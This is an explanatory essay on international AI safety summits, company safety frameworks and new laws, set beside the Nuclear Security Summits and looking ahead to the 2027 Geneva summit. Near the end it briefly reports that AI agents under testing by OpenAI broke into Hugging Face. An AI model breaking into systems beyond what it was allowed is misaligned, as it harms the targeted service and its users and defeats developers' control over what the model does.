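Some evidence suggests that such a body helps. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) assessed 16 companies on an earlier set of promises, made to the Biden administration from 2023. The six highest scorers, all with at least 66%, were the six members of the Forum. But they are also large, rich companies, and most joined the commitments early, so Forum membership may not explain their scores.

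Legislators have done more to preserve the commitment to safety frameworks that developers made at the Seoul summit. Since 1 January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. New York's similar law takes effect a year later. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework. Mistral, which published no framework after Seoul, has signed the code.

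Under these laws, a Californian company can no longer ignore its own framework, but it may be able to weaken the framework first, and it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The laws also have less influence on Chinese developers. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had taken no public position on the European code by June 2026.

### The Nuclear Security Summits

An earlier series, the Nuclear Security Summits, had more lasting results. President Barack Obama started them to keep terrorists from obtaining the material for a nuclear bomb. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Forty-seven countries attended the first summit, and more than 50 attended each of the others.

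Leaders at the nuclear security summits issued non-binding joint statements, much like those of the AI summits. But many also brought a pledge from their own country, which diplomats called a "house gift". In 2010, for example, Ukraine promised to give up its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb. The last of the uranium left the country in March 2012, days before the Seoul nuclear summit. Groups of countries also made joint pledges, called "gift baskets", so those willing to do more did not have to wait for the rest.

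Obama said in 2016 that governments had made more than 260 national pledges at the nuclear security summits and had carried out nearly three quarters of them. That rate is impressive even though governments often pledged things they already planned to do. The pledges were specific, and a leader who made one usually had to face the others again two years later. Many pledges also required a country to act only once, and the result could be hard to reverse. Ukraine, for example, could not easily take back the uranium it had given up. An AI company can quickly rewrite its safety framework after making a commitment.

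The governments also moved some of the work into a permanent body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In The Hague, 35 countries promised to meet the aims of the IAEA's security guidance and to accept regular reviews by foreign experts. The agency published this promise as an official document that autumn, which allowed any member to join. China and India, which had not joined in The Hague, did so later. At the last summit, the leaders adopted action plans for the IAEA, the UN, Interpol and two international partnerships.

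Russia did not attend the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit. In late 2014, after annexing Crimea, it told the organisers that it would take no part in the preparations, objecting that a group of states chosen by the host was trying to direct international organisations with much wider membership. The summit went ahead without Russia, and the other governments kept making pledges. But Russia had the world's largest stock of weapons-usable nuclear material, and the other governments could do nothing to secure it. Around the time it withdrew from the preparations, Russia also ended most of its joint work with the United States on protecting nuclear sites inside Russia.

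Some of the work of the nuclear security summits continued after they ended. The IAEA still holds ministerial conferences on nuclear security, and officials from about 40 countries formed a contact group to follow up the pledges. A stronger treaty on protecting nuclear material came into force in May 2016, after years of pressure at the summits for governments to ratify it. But nothing replaced the regular attention that presidents and prime ministers had given the issue at the summits. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that scores countries' nuclear security, found in 2020 that progress had slowed significantly.

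The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, one of the partnerships that received an action plan in 2016, did much worse than the IAEA. The United States and Russia led it jointly, and its meetings stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A body that two rivals must run together can easily collapse when their relations break down, and the incident channel that Washington and Beijing are planning would carry the same risk.

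AI summits have weaker institutional support than the nuclear security summits had. The IAEA was more than 50 years old when the nuclear summits began, and it had its own inspectors, budget and laboratories. The UN's new panel and dialogue on AI give the subject a permanent place at the UN, but they have no comparable staff or powers.

### What a rotating host does

Each AI summit has had a different host with its own aims, which makes old promises easy to forget. A new host wants a result of its own and gets little credit for checking on its predecessor's. Under the Seoul commitments, companies' frameworks were due by the French summit, but France had changed the summit's focus by then, and the governments in Paris only noted the earlier promises. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed that the 20 companies' promises remained in place but that the future of those promises had become uncertain.

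Rotating the host also has benefits. It spreads the cost, brings in countries that would otherwise have little influence, and protects the series from a change of government in any one country. The Nuclear Security Summits depended heavily on Obama and ended in his last year in office, while the AI summits have continued without American leadership.

Summit commitments can last from one host to the next without a large bureaucracy. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, but the previous, current and next hosts prepare its meetings together. This gives some continuity, but the host of the Miami summit reportedly emptied its agenda, which suggests that the arrangement cannot restrain a determined host.

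### The plan for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Swiss officials seem aware of the problem of continuity. Rediff reported that they described "stable and effective processes" for global discussions on AI governance as a key priority and said they wanted to build on all four earlier summits.

The themes of the 2027 Geneva summit are AI as a source of prosperity and progress and, according to NDTV, its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second theme brings back the word "safe", which governments left out in New Delhi. But the Swiss government's more detailed plan of August 2026, as summarised in ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), refers to trustworthy and responsible AI and does not mention safety separately. The plan does cover the development of AI as well as its use, which is a useful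 addition because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them.

Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will direct the preparations. She knows how a scientific organisation can keep many countries working together for decades, and she also knows the limits of that cooperation, since CERN ended its agreement with Russia in 2024. The government expects to spend nearly 6 million francs. It will accept sponsors but says they may not influence the agenda or the political results. This restriction matters if any sponsors are companies whose earlier promises the summit ought to examine.

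The summit will run back to back with AI for Good, an annual event organised by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology. This lets delegates from poorer countries attend both on one trip and links the summit to a permanent organisation. But AI for Good is mainly a showcase for useful applications. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would be a closer match, but the General Assembly scheduled its 2027 session for New York.

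The Swiss plans from the summer of 2026 mention governments, companies and scientists in general, but do not name the United States or China. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so neither has an obvious reason to stay away. American participation is harder to predict than China's because Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, wants to strengthen global AI governance, which American officials say they totally reject.

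Switzerland might avoid this problem by keeping the process modest. It could publish a list of the promises made at earlier summits, ask each government and company to report on its own promises before the next meeting, and agree with the following host to do the same. This would not give an international body authority over anyone, and it would resemble the part of the Nuclear Security Summits that worked best.

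### Deadlines or cover

Supporters of summits can point to the frameworks that companies published just before the Paris meeting. Without that deadline, some would probably have appeared later or not at all, and legislators in California and New York would have had fewer examples to build on. Summits also introduce officials to one another, and the institutes' network and the scientific report both continued after the meetings that started them. The argument that summits build contacts is weaker for the great powers, because the presidents of the United States and China agreed on their dialogue and incident channel at their own meetings, without help from the AI summits.

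Critics reply that a summit lets governments and companies look active with very little effort. Z.ai and Mistral have remained on the British list since 2024 without publishing a framework. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave some companies without frameworks slightly better grades for signing safety commitments, though one reviewer dismissed those commitments as "generic".

Summits would be harmful only if they replaced something better, and there is little evidence that they have. European and American legislators passed their laws on frontier AI during the same years as the summits, and drew on the frameworks that companies had promised there. Summits are more likely to help hide inaction when nobody revisits earlier promises. The Geneva summit could change this with little effort by opening with a public account of who has done what since Seoul. The eight companies that have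 still not published a framework would then have to explain why to the governments that accepted their promise.
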